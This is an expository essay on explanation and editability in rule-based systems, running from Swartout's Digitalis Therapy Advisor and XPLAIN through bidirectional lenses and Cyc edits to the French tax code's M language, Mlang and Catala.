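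Pauker, Silverman and Gorry built the Digitalis Therapy Advisor to help with this. It recommended a dose, lowered it for patients likely to be unusually sensitive, and adjusted it again after the physician reported how the patient responded. *A Digitalis Therapy Advisor with Explanations* (Swartout, 1977) describes how the program could explain, in English, both its methods and how it had applied them in a particular session.

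A programmer can write such explanations by hand and store each one beside the code it describes. Swartout calls this canned text, and it can go out of date when the code changes. His own routines, like MYCIN's, translated the code that the computer ran, so the explanations changed with the code.

In simplified notation, this is how the advisor checked a patient's calcium:

```
if calcium > 10 or the patient is getting intravenous calcium:
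    calcium_factor = 0.75
    add "hypercalcemia" to reasons_for_reduction
else:
    calcium_factor = 1.00
    remove "hypercalcemia" from reasons_for_reduction
```

The physician saw these steps as numbered English sentences, such as "I SET THE FACTOR OF REDUCTION DUE TO HYPERCALCEMIA TO 0.75." Hypercalcemia is too much calcium in the blood.

She could work out from the English that a reading of 10.1 changes the factor and a reading of 9.9 doesn't. She could probably guess that the patient would get about three quarters of the usual dose. But she couldn't find out why calcium matters to someone taking digitalis, why the limit is 10, or why the factor is 0.75 and not 0.5. She needs to know these things to decide whether to follow the advice if her patient's reading is 10.1.

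She could also type "why?" when the program prompted her for the calcium level. The reply was that the program's top goal was to begin therapy, that checking sensitivities was one step in doing this, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. This accurately described the program's current step but gave no medical reason for the question.

Swartout's other main example is a patient with myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid gland. The advisor kept a trace of what it did for each patient, and its English account of this case listed four actions:

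| What the advisor reported | What the step was for |
|---|---|
| Added myxedema to the present and correctable conditions | Record keeping |
| Removed myxedema from the degradable conditions | Record keeping |
| Set the reduction factor for myxedema to 0.67 | Lowering the dose |
| Added myxedema to the reasons for reduction | Record keeping |

The program needed the three record-keeping steps to record why it had lowered the dose, but Swartout thought they were more likely to confuse a physician than help her. The list of "reasons" contained only the names of conditions, so a physician could learn from it that myxedema had triggered the reduction, but not why myxedema calls for a lower dose.

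Swartout compares the missing knowledge to knowing what baking powder is for, which a cook doesn't need to know to bake a good cake from a recipe. Similarly, the programmers used medical knowledge to write the advisor, but the advisor could run without most of it.

A better translator wouldn't have helped, because the code doesn't contain the reason. Suppose two programmers each set the calcium factor to 0.75 with the same line of code, one because a clinical trial supports that number and the other because it seems about right. The two programs are identical, so any translation that describes only the code is the same for both. It can pass the round trip, preserve the meaning and describe the program's behaviour completely, but a physician reading it still can't tell which reason the programmer had.

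### Questions from people who used the advisor

In spring 1979, Swartout asked medical students and fellows to run the advisor and say aloud any questions they had. He answered the questions himself, recorded the conversations and had them transcribed. He found three kinds of question.

Some questions were about method. One user wanted to know how the advisor had calculated its "body store goal", which was lower than the user expected. The advisor's explanation routines could answer that because the calculation was in the code.

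Others asked for a justification. A user who had read the recommendations asked, "Why do we want to make a temporary reduction?" Swartout replied that the patient was about to have surgery, and that even surgery that isn't on the heart can make people more sensitive to digitalis. The explanation routines couldn't have produced this answer.

Users were also unsure what some terms meant. One of the program's questions was whether the patient's renal (kidney) function was stable. One patient's kidneys were not normal but weren't getting worse, and the user didn't know that "stable" covered this. The printer had displayed the right word, and neither a longer trace nor a medical reason would have cleared up the confusion.

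Swartout calls these trials informal and did not formally analyze the transcripts. The trials show that people using such a program ask for reasons, but not how often they ask or whether getting reasons improves their decisions.

Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, credits Clancey with noticing that the knowledge in rule-based systems, like that in programs written as procedures, is often too "compiled". For example, a rule might forbid tetracycline, an antibiotic, for children under eight. Physicians avoid the drug at that age because it can permanently stain teeth that are still forming, but the rule mentions only the age and the drug.

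A physician who knows the reason for the rule can see that the age of eight is a rough limit, since teeth don't all form on the same day. If a child has a dangerous infection and no other drug will work, she can decide that stained teeth are the lesser harm. She can also tell that halving the dose because the child is small wouldn't address the reason for the rule. Neither the original Lisp nor a faithful translation of it helps a reader make these judgments.

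### XPLAIN

The programmers had used the missing knowledge when they wrote the advisor, so Swartout had a computer write the advisor instead and record how it did so. His system, XPLAIN, contains an automatic programmer that starts with a general goal, "administer digitalis", and breaks it into smaller goals until only basic operations are left. Those operations make up the new advisor. The record of how each goal led to the next is called the refinement structure.

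XPLAIN draws on two stores of medical knowledge. One, the domain model, contains facts, mostly about causes. For example, too much calcium, too little potassium, damage to the heart muscle and a high level of digitalis all increase the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its normal pacemaker. Increased automaticity can lead to ventricular fibrillation, which stops the heart from pumping and kills an untreated patient within minutes.

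The domain principles describe what to do with such facts. One of them, slightly simplified, is:

```
goal:       anticipate the toxicity of a drug
rationale:  some finding causes a danger, and
            more of the drug causes the same danger
method:     if the finding exists, reduce the dose
            otherwise, keep the dose as it is
```

This principle doesn't mention digitalis or calcium. XPLAIN turns it into part of the advisor as follows:

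1. The goal to refine is "anticipate digitalis toxicity". This matches the principle's goal if the drug is digitalis.
2. XPLAIN searches the domain model for findings that fit the rationale. It finds three: high calcium, low potassium and damage to the heart muscle.
3. It makes a copy of the method for each finding, such as "If calcium is high, reduce the dose of digitalis."
4. A patient may have more than one of these conditions, so XPLAIN has to decide how to combine the copies. It checks that none of the conditions causes another and that their effects add up. It then arranges the three checks in a row, so that each one starts with the dose the previous one produced.
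5. It refines "reduce the dose" into a multiplication by a constant below 1. Subtraction could produce a negative dose if a patient had several conditions, and multiplication can't.
6. It prompts the person building the system for any constants and thresholds it lacks.

In one of Swartout's examples, the constant for high calcium is 0.8, which reduces a dose of 0.25 to 0.20. If the constant for low potassium were also 0.8, a patient with both conditions would get 0.16.

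When a physician types "why?" at the prompt for potassium, XPLAIN finds the principle that put this step in the program and prints the facts that matched its rationale: "Decreased serum-k causes increased automaticity, which may cause a change to ventricular fibrillation." It adds that digitalis also increases automaticity, so the system lowers the dose when potassium is low. If the physician then asks about calcium, XPLAIN gives a shorter answer that mentions the similarity to potassium.

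XPLAIN's English generator was fairly simple. Swartout attributes the better explanations mainly to the automatic programmer, which made the reasons behind the code available for the generator to translate.

XPLAIN can also leave record-keeping steps out of explanations for physicians, if the person who writes a principle marks those steps as being of interest only to computer specialists. The new advisor, for example, uses a count of premature heartbeats. A physician who asks why learns that extra ones are a moderately specific sign of digitalis poisoning. Someone maintaining the program can display the hidden steps and see that it compares the count with a baseline of 5. The shorter explanation is easier to read, but a physician who sees only that version can't predict what the program will do with a count of 6.

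### Reasons that XPLAIN could not give

A physician could learn from XPLAIN why high calcium lowers the dose, but not why the reduction is a fifth. The old advisor multiplied the dose by 0.75 and the new one by 0.8. XPLAIN could not explain the change because a person had typed the number in. For a drug with such a narrow margin of safety, the size of the reduction matters about as much as the direction.

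XPLAIN couldn't explain its checks on how conditions combine either. Swartout at first thought of these as computing matters, but recognised that whether two conditions add to each other's effects is a medical question, and that physicians should be able to get an answer.

XPLAIN was also unfinished. It wrote the parts of the advisor that anticipate and assess poisoning, but not the part that judges whether the drug is working. The 1979 trials used the old advisor, so they can't show whether physicians would have found XPLAIN's answers more useful.

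Swartout first planned to write the record of reasons by hand, because he feared that automatic programming would be too hard. He changed his mind when he realised that a computer would need much the same knowledge to explain a program properly as to write it. He suspected that this was true in general, but one program is little evidence for it. XPLAIN also accepts parts that people have programmed by hand. It can translate these parts into English, but it can't give the reasons for them.

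Meanwhile his colleague Bill Long was developing another version of the advisor in Lisp. It was medically more advanced than the one XPLAIN wrote, but unlike that one, it couldn't justify what it did.

### The thyroid rule turns out to be wrong

Having to write down the reasons exposed a mistake in the old advisor. It assumed that myxedema, like high calcium, makes patients more sensitive to digitalis. When Swartout and his colleagues tried to fit this into the domain model, myxedema failed the check that its effects add to those of the other conditions. They returned to the medical literature and found that myxedema causes digitalis to build up by slowing its removal through the kidneys, rather than by making the heart more sensitive to it.

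The difference affects the dose. Suppose a typical patient should have 1 milligram of the drug in the body and loses 0.3 milligrams a day, so he needs a daily dose of 0.3 milligrams to replace it. A more sensitive patient should have less in the body, perhaps 0.75 milligrams. A patient who removes the drug slowly should still have 1 milligram, but if he loses only 0.2 milligrams a day, he needs a daily dose of 0.2 milligrams. The old factor of 0.67 happens to give him the right daily dose, but it would give the wrong one if the disease had slowed removal by half instead of a third.

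The old advisor's account of the thyroid case matched the code in every line, but the step it described was medically mistaken. A cardiologist might have noticed that myxedema didn't belong with the other conditions, but would have had to supply the reasoning that the program lacked.

A written reason can still be wrong. If someone had added an arrow from myxedema to increased automaticity and recorded the effects as additive, XPLAIN would have written the faulty check and explained it fluently. The explanation would have been faithful, because the program would have contained the check for that reason, and a physician might have found it convincing. But she could have looked the claim up in a textbook, which she couldn't do with "I set the factor to 0.67."

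Experts can also reject an explanation for reasons other than a factual error. In Swartout's first design, the part of the advisor that assesses poisoning would follow the causal model's arrows from digitalis to its effects and combine what it found on the way. Pauker, the team's cardiologist, was uncomfortable with this because it wasn't how he reasoned. He looked for signs in three groups, according to how specifically they pointed to digitalis. Swartout changed the design, and the new program multiplied its scores for the three groups by 4, 2 and 1 before adding them.

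Physicians would probably find the second version easier to recognise. But Swartout couldn't compare how accurately the two versions detected poisoning, because he had abandoned the first before finishing it.

### Building the explanation separately

If a program doesn't contain the reasons behind it, they may be hard to work out afterwards. Swartout considered a system that would analyse finished code and match it with general principles, which might work even for programs written without explanation in mind. But the system would need as much medical knowledge as XPLAIN, and several principles might fit the same code. For the line that sets the calcium factor to 0.75, the analysis couldn't establish whether the number came from a trial or a guess.

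Wick and Thompson (1992) argue in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* that most explanations are little more than a trace of an expert system's detailed steps, so they suit the engineers who maintain the system better than the people who use it. In their approach, a separate problem-solving process builds the explanation, which doesn't have to follow the system's original line of reasoning.

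People often explain things this way. A physician may recognise a disease at a glance and then give the patient an orderly argument from the test results. If the argument is sound, it is a good reason to believe her, even though it doesn't record how she reached the diagnosis.

The drawback is that an explanation can be medically sound and still misdescribe the program. If the old Digitalis Advisor had a separate explainer that used an up-to-date medical textbook, it might print "The dose is lower because the patient's thyroid disease slows the removal of digitalis" for the patient with myxedema. This is true of the patient, and a lower dose is reasonable. But a physician who reads it will assume that the advisor has estimated how fast the drug leaves the body. In fact the advisor has applied a fixed factor for a sensitivity that the patient doesn't have, a mistake that XPLAIN's checks exposed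 and this explanation hides.

Swartout discussed a deliberate form of the same thing, which he called "white lies". The old advisor lowered the dose by a fixed percentage whenever potassium fell below a certain level. Long's version reduced it more the further potassium fell. The older rule is easier to understand, so Swartout suggested that a system could show it first and then use a record of the differences to explain how the system actually works. A physician who stopped reading after the older rule would expect too large a reduction for a patient whose potassium was only slightly low.

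A separately built explanation can therefore help a physician decide whether a recommendation is sound, if she can check the argument herself. But it is poor evidence of how the system reached the recommendation or what it will do with the next patient. A screen could show what the program did under one heading and the medical case for it under another. If the two didn't match, as in the thyroid example, the physician might notice.

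### Does readable code contain the reasons?

The code that checks calcium is short and uses ordinary medical words. A programmer who reads it learns what the physician learned from the English, but neither learns why calcium matters. Well-organised code doesn't solve this. The old advisor's "check sensitivities" procedure called a separate procedure for each condition. Swartout had followed the usual advice on structuring programs, but much of the reasoning behind the structure remained in the programmers' heads.

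Source code can have comments, however. A programmer could have written "calcium increases automaticity, and so does digitalis" beside the calcium check. Only readers of the source would see this reason, since the internal representation doesn't include comments. Source code therefore has an advantage over a rendering, but only where someone has written the comment. The builders of a knowledge base can remove this advantage by storing the reason as text attached to the rule, so that the printer can display the rule and the reason together.

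Either way, the reason is canned text, so a comment justifying a limit of 10 can remain after someone changes the limit to 11. XPLAIN's reasons are tied more closely to the code because the automatic programmer generates the code from them. If someone deletes the arrow from calcium to automaticity and runs the automatic programmer again, the new advisor will have neither the calcium check nor the reason for it. This works only if people make changes in the model and rebuild the program. If they edit the finished program by hand, the record will no longer match it.

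When a program learns a rule from data, there may be no medical reason to record. The program can log that a temperature of 37.8°C separated the outcomes best. That explains how the rule got into the system and is some evidence that it works for similar patients. It doesn't explain why temperature matters, or show whether the rule will hold in a hospital where most patients have already taken medicine for their fever. Someone would have to investigate both questions, whether the program stored the rule as a tree of numbers or as a line of readable code.

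## Can people correct a system through its translation?

Once the MIT researchers knew that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis, a programmer could have corrected the old Digitalis Advisor by editing its source code. A physician who had only the English translation of that code could have pointed to the faulty step but not changed it, because the advisor couldn't turn edited English back into code. Programmers can build a translation layer that works in both directions, so that when a physician edits a sentence, the system changes the stored rule to match. This is as good as editing readable code only if she can predict what her edit will do.

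### Writing an edit back

Foster, Greenwald and colleagues (2007), in *Combinators for Bi-Directional Tree Transformations*, call a two-way translation of this kind a lens. It consists of two functions, *get* and *put*. The *get* function takes a stored record s and produces a view v, which the user sees. The *put* function takes the old record and the edited view and produces a new record.

One example is an address book that stores a phone number and a web address for each person but displays only the phone number. If the user changes Pat's number, `put` has to write the new number and keep the web address that the user couldn't see. So `put` needs the old record, whereas the parser in a round trip has only the text.

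Foster and colleagues call a lens well-behaved if it obeys two laws:

```
put(s, get(s)) = s
get(put(s, v)) = v
```

Under the first law, saving without changing anything leaves the record as it was. Under the second, a user who saves an edit and opens the record again sees exactly what she entered.

Suppose that a screen shows the Digitalis Advisor's calcium rule without its factor:

```
s      = (limit 10, factor 0.75)
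get(s) = "If calcium is above 10, lower the dose."
```

A cardiologist changes the 10 to 11. A put that writes the new limit and keeps the factor gives (11, 0.75) and satisfies both laws. A put that writes the limit but resets the factor to a default of 1 satisfies the second law, since the screen shows the 11 she typed, but breaks the first. If she opens the rule and saves it unchanged, (10, 0.75) becomes (10, 1). The dose is then multiplied by 1, so patients no longer get the reduction that the screen still describes.

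Breaking the second law does less harm here because the user can see the result. If the store holds only whole numbers and she types 10.5, put might save 10, and the screen would change to 10.

The two laws still allow some bad edits. Consider a put that leaves an unchanged record alone but resets the factor to 1 whenever the limit changes. It obeys both laws, and the cardiologist's edit still switches off the reduction. Foster and colleagues point out that there are generally many ways to pair a put with a given get, and they discuss an optional third law that would exclude this one:

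```
put(put(s, v), w) = put(s, w)
```

A second edit then completely overwrites the first. If w is the original view, get(s), the right-hand side is put(s, get(s)), which equals s by the first law. So changing the limit to 11 and back to 10 restores the whole record, including the hidden factor. The put that resets the factor fails this test because it ends with (10, 1). Foster and colleagues don't require the third law because several of their own building blocks break it for reasons they consider practically unavoidable.

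A put can satisfy all three laws and still change the factor. For example, it could keep the limit times the factor constant at 7.5. Changing the limit to 11 would then lower the factor from 0.75 to about 0.68, so the program would cut doses by about a third instead of a quarter, even though the reader edited only the limit. Changing the limit back would restore the factor to 0.75. A reader can predict the effect of her edit only if the screen shows the factor or she knows what put does with it.

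A read-only screen also obeys the first two laws if its put function returns no result for any changed view. Foster and colleagues therefore also want put to accept every edit that the view allows. Put then has to supply missing values when a user adds a record. In their address book, a new friend called Jo gets google.com as her web address. A default factor in a new dosing rule would be a medical decision that nobody had made, so prompting for the number, as XPLAIN did, would be safer.

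Foster and colleagues designed a small language in which one expression defines both get and put. Any expression that passes the language's type rules obeys the two basic laws, so programmers don't have to check the laws for each lens.

### Deleting a sentence from Cyc

The hidden factor is at least in the same record as the sentence. In Cyc, which has a readable level and an internal level, the effect of an edit also depends on other statements.

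In the earlier example, Cyc could work out that Jack's last name was Baker from his grandfather Tom's. Suppose someone has also entered "Jack's last name is Baker" as a separate statement, and an editor who learns that Jack has changed his name deletes it with Cyc's Unassert operation. Unassert removes an axiom, which is a statement that someone entered, but the statement stays true if other axioms imply it. Cyc would therefore still answer Baker when asked for Jack's last name. Another operation, Deny, also tries to stop the statement from following from other axioms.

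To do that, Deny has to change something the editor didn't mention. If it removed Tom's last name, Cyc would also lose the last name of Jack's father, Ned. Removing the statement that Jack is Ned's son would delete a true fact. The editor would probably prefer to keep the rule and add an exception for Jack, but she can't do that by deleting a sentence.

Whether Unassert satisfies the second law depends on what the screen lists. If it lists only axioms, the deleted sentence disappears and everything else stays, as she wanted. If it also lists conclusions, the sentence comes back the next time she looks. In that case, no put could satisfy the law for this edit, because the sentences she left imply the one she deleted. The best response might be to refuse the edit and show her those sentences.

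The choice gets harder in a dense hierarchy. In the earlier example of 20 two-category layers, deleting a statement that links two of the middle layers breaks only a quarter of the million or so routes from the bottom category to the top one. To stop Cyc from drawing the conclusion, an editor has to delete at least two statements, and only two pairs would work. The editor could delete the two that place the bottom category in the layer above it, which would leave the bottom category belonging to nothing, or the two that link the top category to the layer below it, which would leave no other category belonging to the top one.

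Readable code has the same problem. If the editor deleted the sentence about Jack from a text file and rebuilt Cyc from the file, the other statements would still imply it. She would need to know which other statements imply it, whether she edits a file or a rendering.

### The form that people change

The GNU General Public License, a widely used free software licence, requires anyone who distributes a compiled program under it to make the source code available. Version 3 defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it". The licence is meant to let recipients change the program. A definition based on readability wouldn't ensure this, because a company could hand over readable text generated by another program and keep the files its own programmers edit.

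Anyone who changed the generated text would lose her changes the next time the company ran the generator. She could maintain the changed text herself, but she would have to copy every later improvement into it by hand. So a rendering can be accurate and readable without being source code in the licence's sense.

Since the definition depends on what people prefer to edit, a text's status can change. If the programmers threw away the original files and maintained the generated text from then on, that text would become the source. English sentences could even be the source code of a rule base, if its experts made all their corrections in English and a reliable put function wrote them back to the rules. The definition is harder to apply to rules that a program learned from data. Their developers may prefer to change the data and retrain the program, in which case a printout of the rules would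 be something like a compiled program.

To change a program, a person also needs whatever builds and runs it, and the licence covers the scripts for this too. The French state published most of the rules in its income tax program, but not the other parts people needed to run them.

### The French income tax program

The French tax office, the DGFiP, uses a program to calculate what households owe from the online forms they fill in. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko, 2020) describes the program's parts. Most of the tax rules are written in M, a language the tax office designed in 1990, and a compiler translates about 90,000 lines of M into 535,000 lines of C. For every rule, the C contains one calculation to determine whether the result is defined and another to work out its value, so anyone who changed a rule in the C would have to change both consistently.

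After many freedom-of-information requests, the tax office published most of the M rules. It withheld another 35,000 lines, known as "inter", which its staff had started writing directly in C in 1995 because M couldn't express calculations that involve several tax years. This code runs the M rules several times with different values and combines the results. The tax office feared that publishing it would expose security flaws, but without it nobody outside the office could reproduce the calculation.

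The published rules were also hard to interpret without the compiler. Here is a simplified version of a made-up rule that Merigoux and colleagues use to illustrate M:

```
TAXBREAK = if (CHILDREN + 0 > 2)
           then max(MINBREAK, TAX * 20 / 100)
           else MINBREAK endif ;
```

The `+ 0` handles boxes that taxpayers leave blank. A blank box has the value "undefined" in M, and adding 0 turns this into 0. A careful programmer might delete the `+ 0` because it looks like a leftover, but the comparison with 2 would then be undefined, and so would the whole rule. Subtracting an undefined amount in M is the same as subtracting 0, so a childless couple who left the box blank, owed €1,500 and were due a minimum break of €200 would pay €1,500 instead of €1,300.

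The researchers took over a year to work out how M behaves. They started with the tax office's simplified online calculator, entering cases by hand and comparing its answers with their own. Their results persuaded the tax office to take them seriously, and the office let them read the compiler's code on site as long as they took no information away. There they learned about the withheld C and about M's unusual rounding. To round a positive number, the program adds 0.50005 and drops the fraction, so 2.49996 becomes 3.

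Merigoux and colleagues then wrote a new compiler, Mlang, and a small language, M++, to replace the withheld C code. The old C code and the M rules shared one memory, so a run of the rules could in principle leave behind a value that affected the next run. M++ runs the rules on a copy of the memory and keeps only the results that the programmer lists. They found that the existing calculation didn't depend on any leftover values, which a reader of the published rules could not have checked.

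### How they tested it

The tax office's lawyers write test cases by hand each year. Merigoux and colleagues could use 476 of them, and their version gave the official result every time. Randomly changing these cases produced another 1,267 valid ones, and the results again all matched, but the new cases were too similar to the originals to test much more. A fuzzer then generated about 30,000 valid tax returns, which the researchers reduced to 275. These reached parts of the calculation that the official tests had missed, and they exposed a few bugs in Mlang. The researchers never received the tests for tax that the office adjusts after an audit.

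With a working version, the researchers could change the calculation and see the effect. When they replaced the usual 64-bit numbers with 1,024-bit ones, all the tests still passed. When they changed how the computer rounds after each operation, some results were wrong. They also used Mlang to produce a version for people with only a salary and a marital status to report. It had 553 instructions, while the full program had 656,020 before any simplification.

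By September 2022, Mlang had passed all the tax office's private tests for incomes from 2018 to 2021, according to the project's own documentation, MLanguage's *The Mlang compiler*. The documentation warns that passing means only that Mlang reproduces the tax office's calculation. If the tax office had misread the law, Mlang would repeat the mistake.

### From the researchers to the tax office

Merigoux and colleagues expected the tax office to process every return with Mlang within a few years. The French software company OCamlPro later listed work on a production version among its projects. In January 2026 the researchers' public copy of the code became read-only. At about the same time, a copy appeared in the tax office's own space on a public code-sharing site, according to the *Mlang* entry in code.gouv.fr's catalogue of open-source software, which also records further updates in April.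 The tax office therefore seems to have taken over the code, though this doesn't establish that it now calculates people's tax with Mlang.

Anyone can now take the published rules, change one and run the result, which they couldn't do when the state first released them. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) argues that the new language also lets people understand and debate French tax law in new ways. But to correct a rule, someone has to know which law it is meant to implement. *Catala* (2022), an article in the bulletin of the French computer science society, examines an expression from one of the published M files and concludes that nobody could trace it to an article of law without knowing what its author was thinking.

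Merigoux and others designed Catala, a newer programming language, to make this easier. Programmers place each piece of code beside the legal text it implements, and can write a general rule in one place and its exceptions elsewhere, as legislators do. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) illustrates this with an imaginary income tax. The general rate is 20%, but households that earn no more than $10,000 pay 10%, and households with three or more children pay 15%.

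A family with three children and an income of $9,000 qualifies for both exceptions. In an ordinary program, the rate might depend on which condition the programmer happened to put first. The family would then owe either $900 or $1,350, and people might not notice that the law doesn't settle which. Catala reports a conflict instead, unless someone has specified which exception takes priority.

If legislators added the exception for large families later, a programmer could insert it correctly and still overlook families that are also poor. CUTECat searches for such cases automatically by generating households that cover every possible path through the program. For the French housing benefit, a program of nearly 20,000 lines, it generated 186,390 test cases in less than seven hours of processor time. When it finds a conflict, it displays an example household, and a lawyer must then decide which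 rate the law intends.
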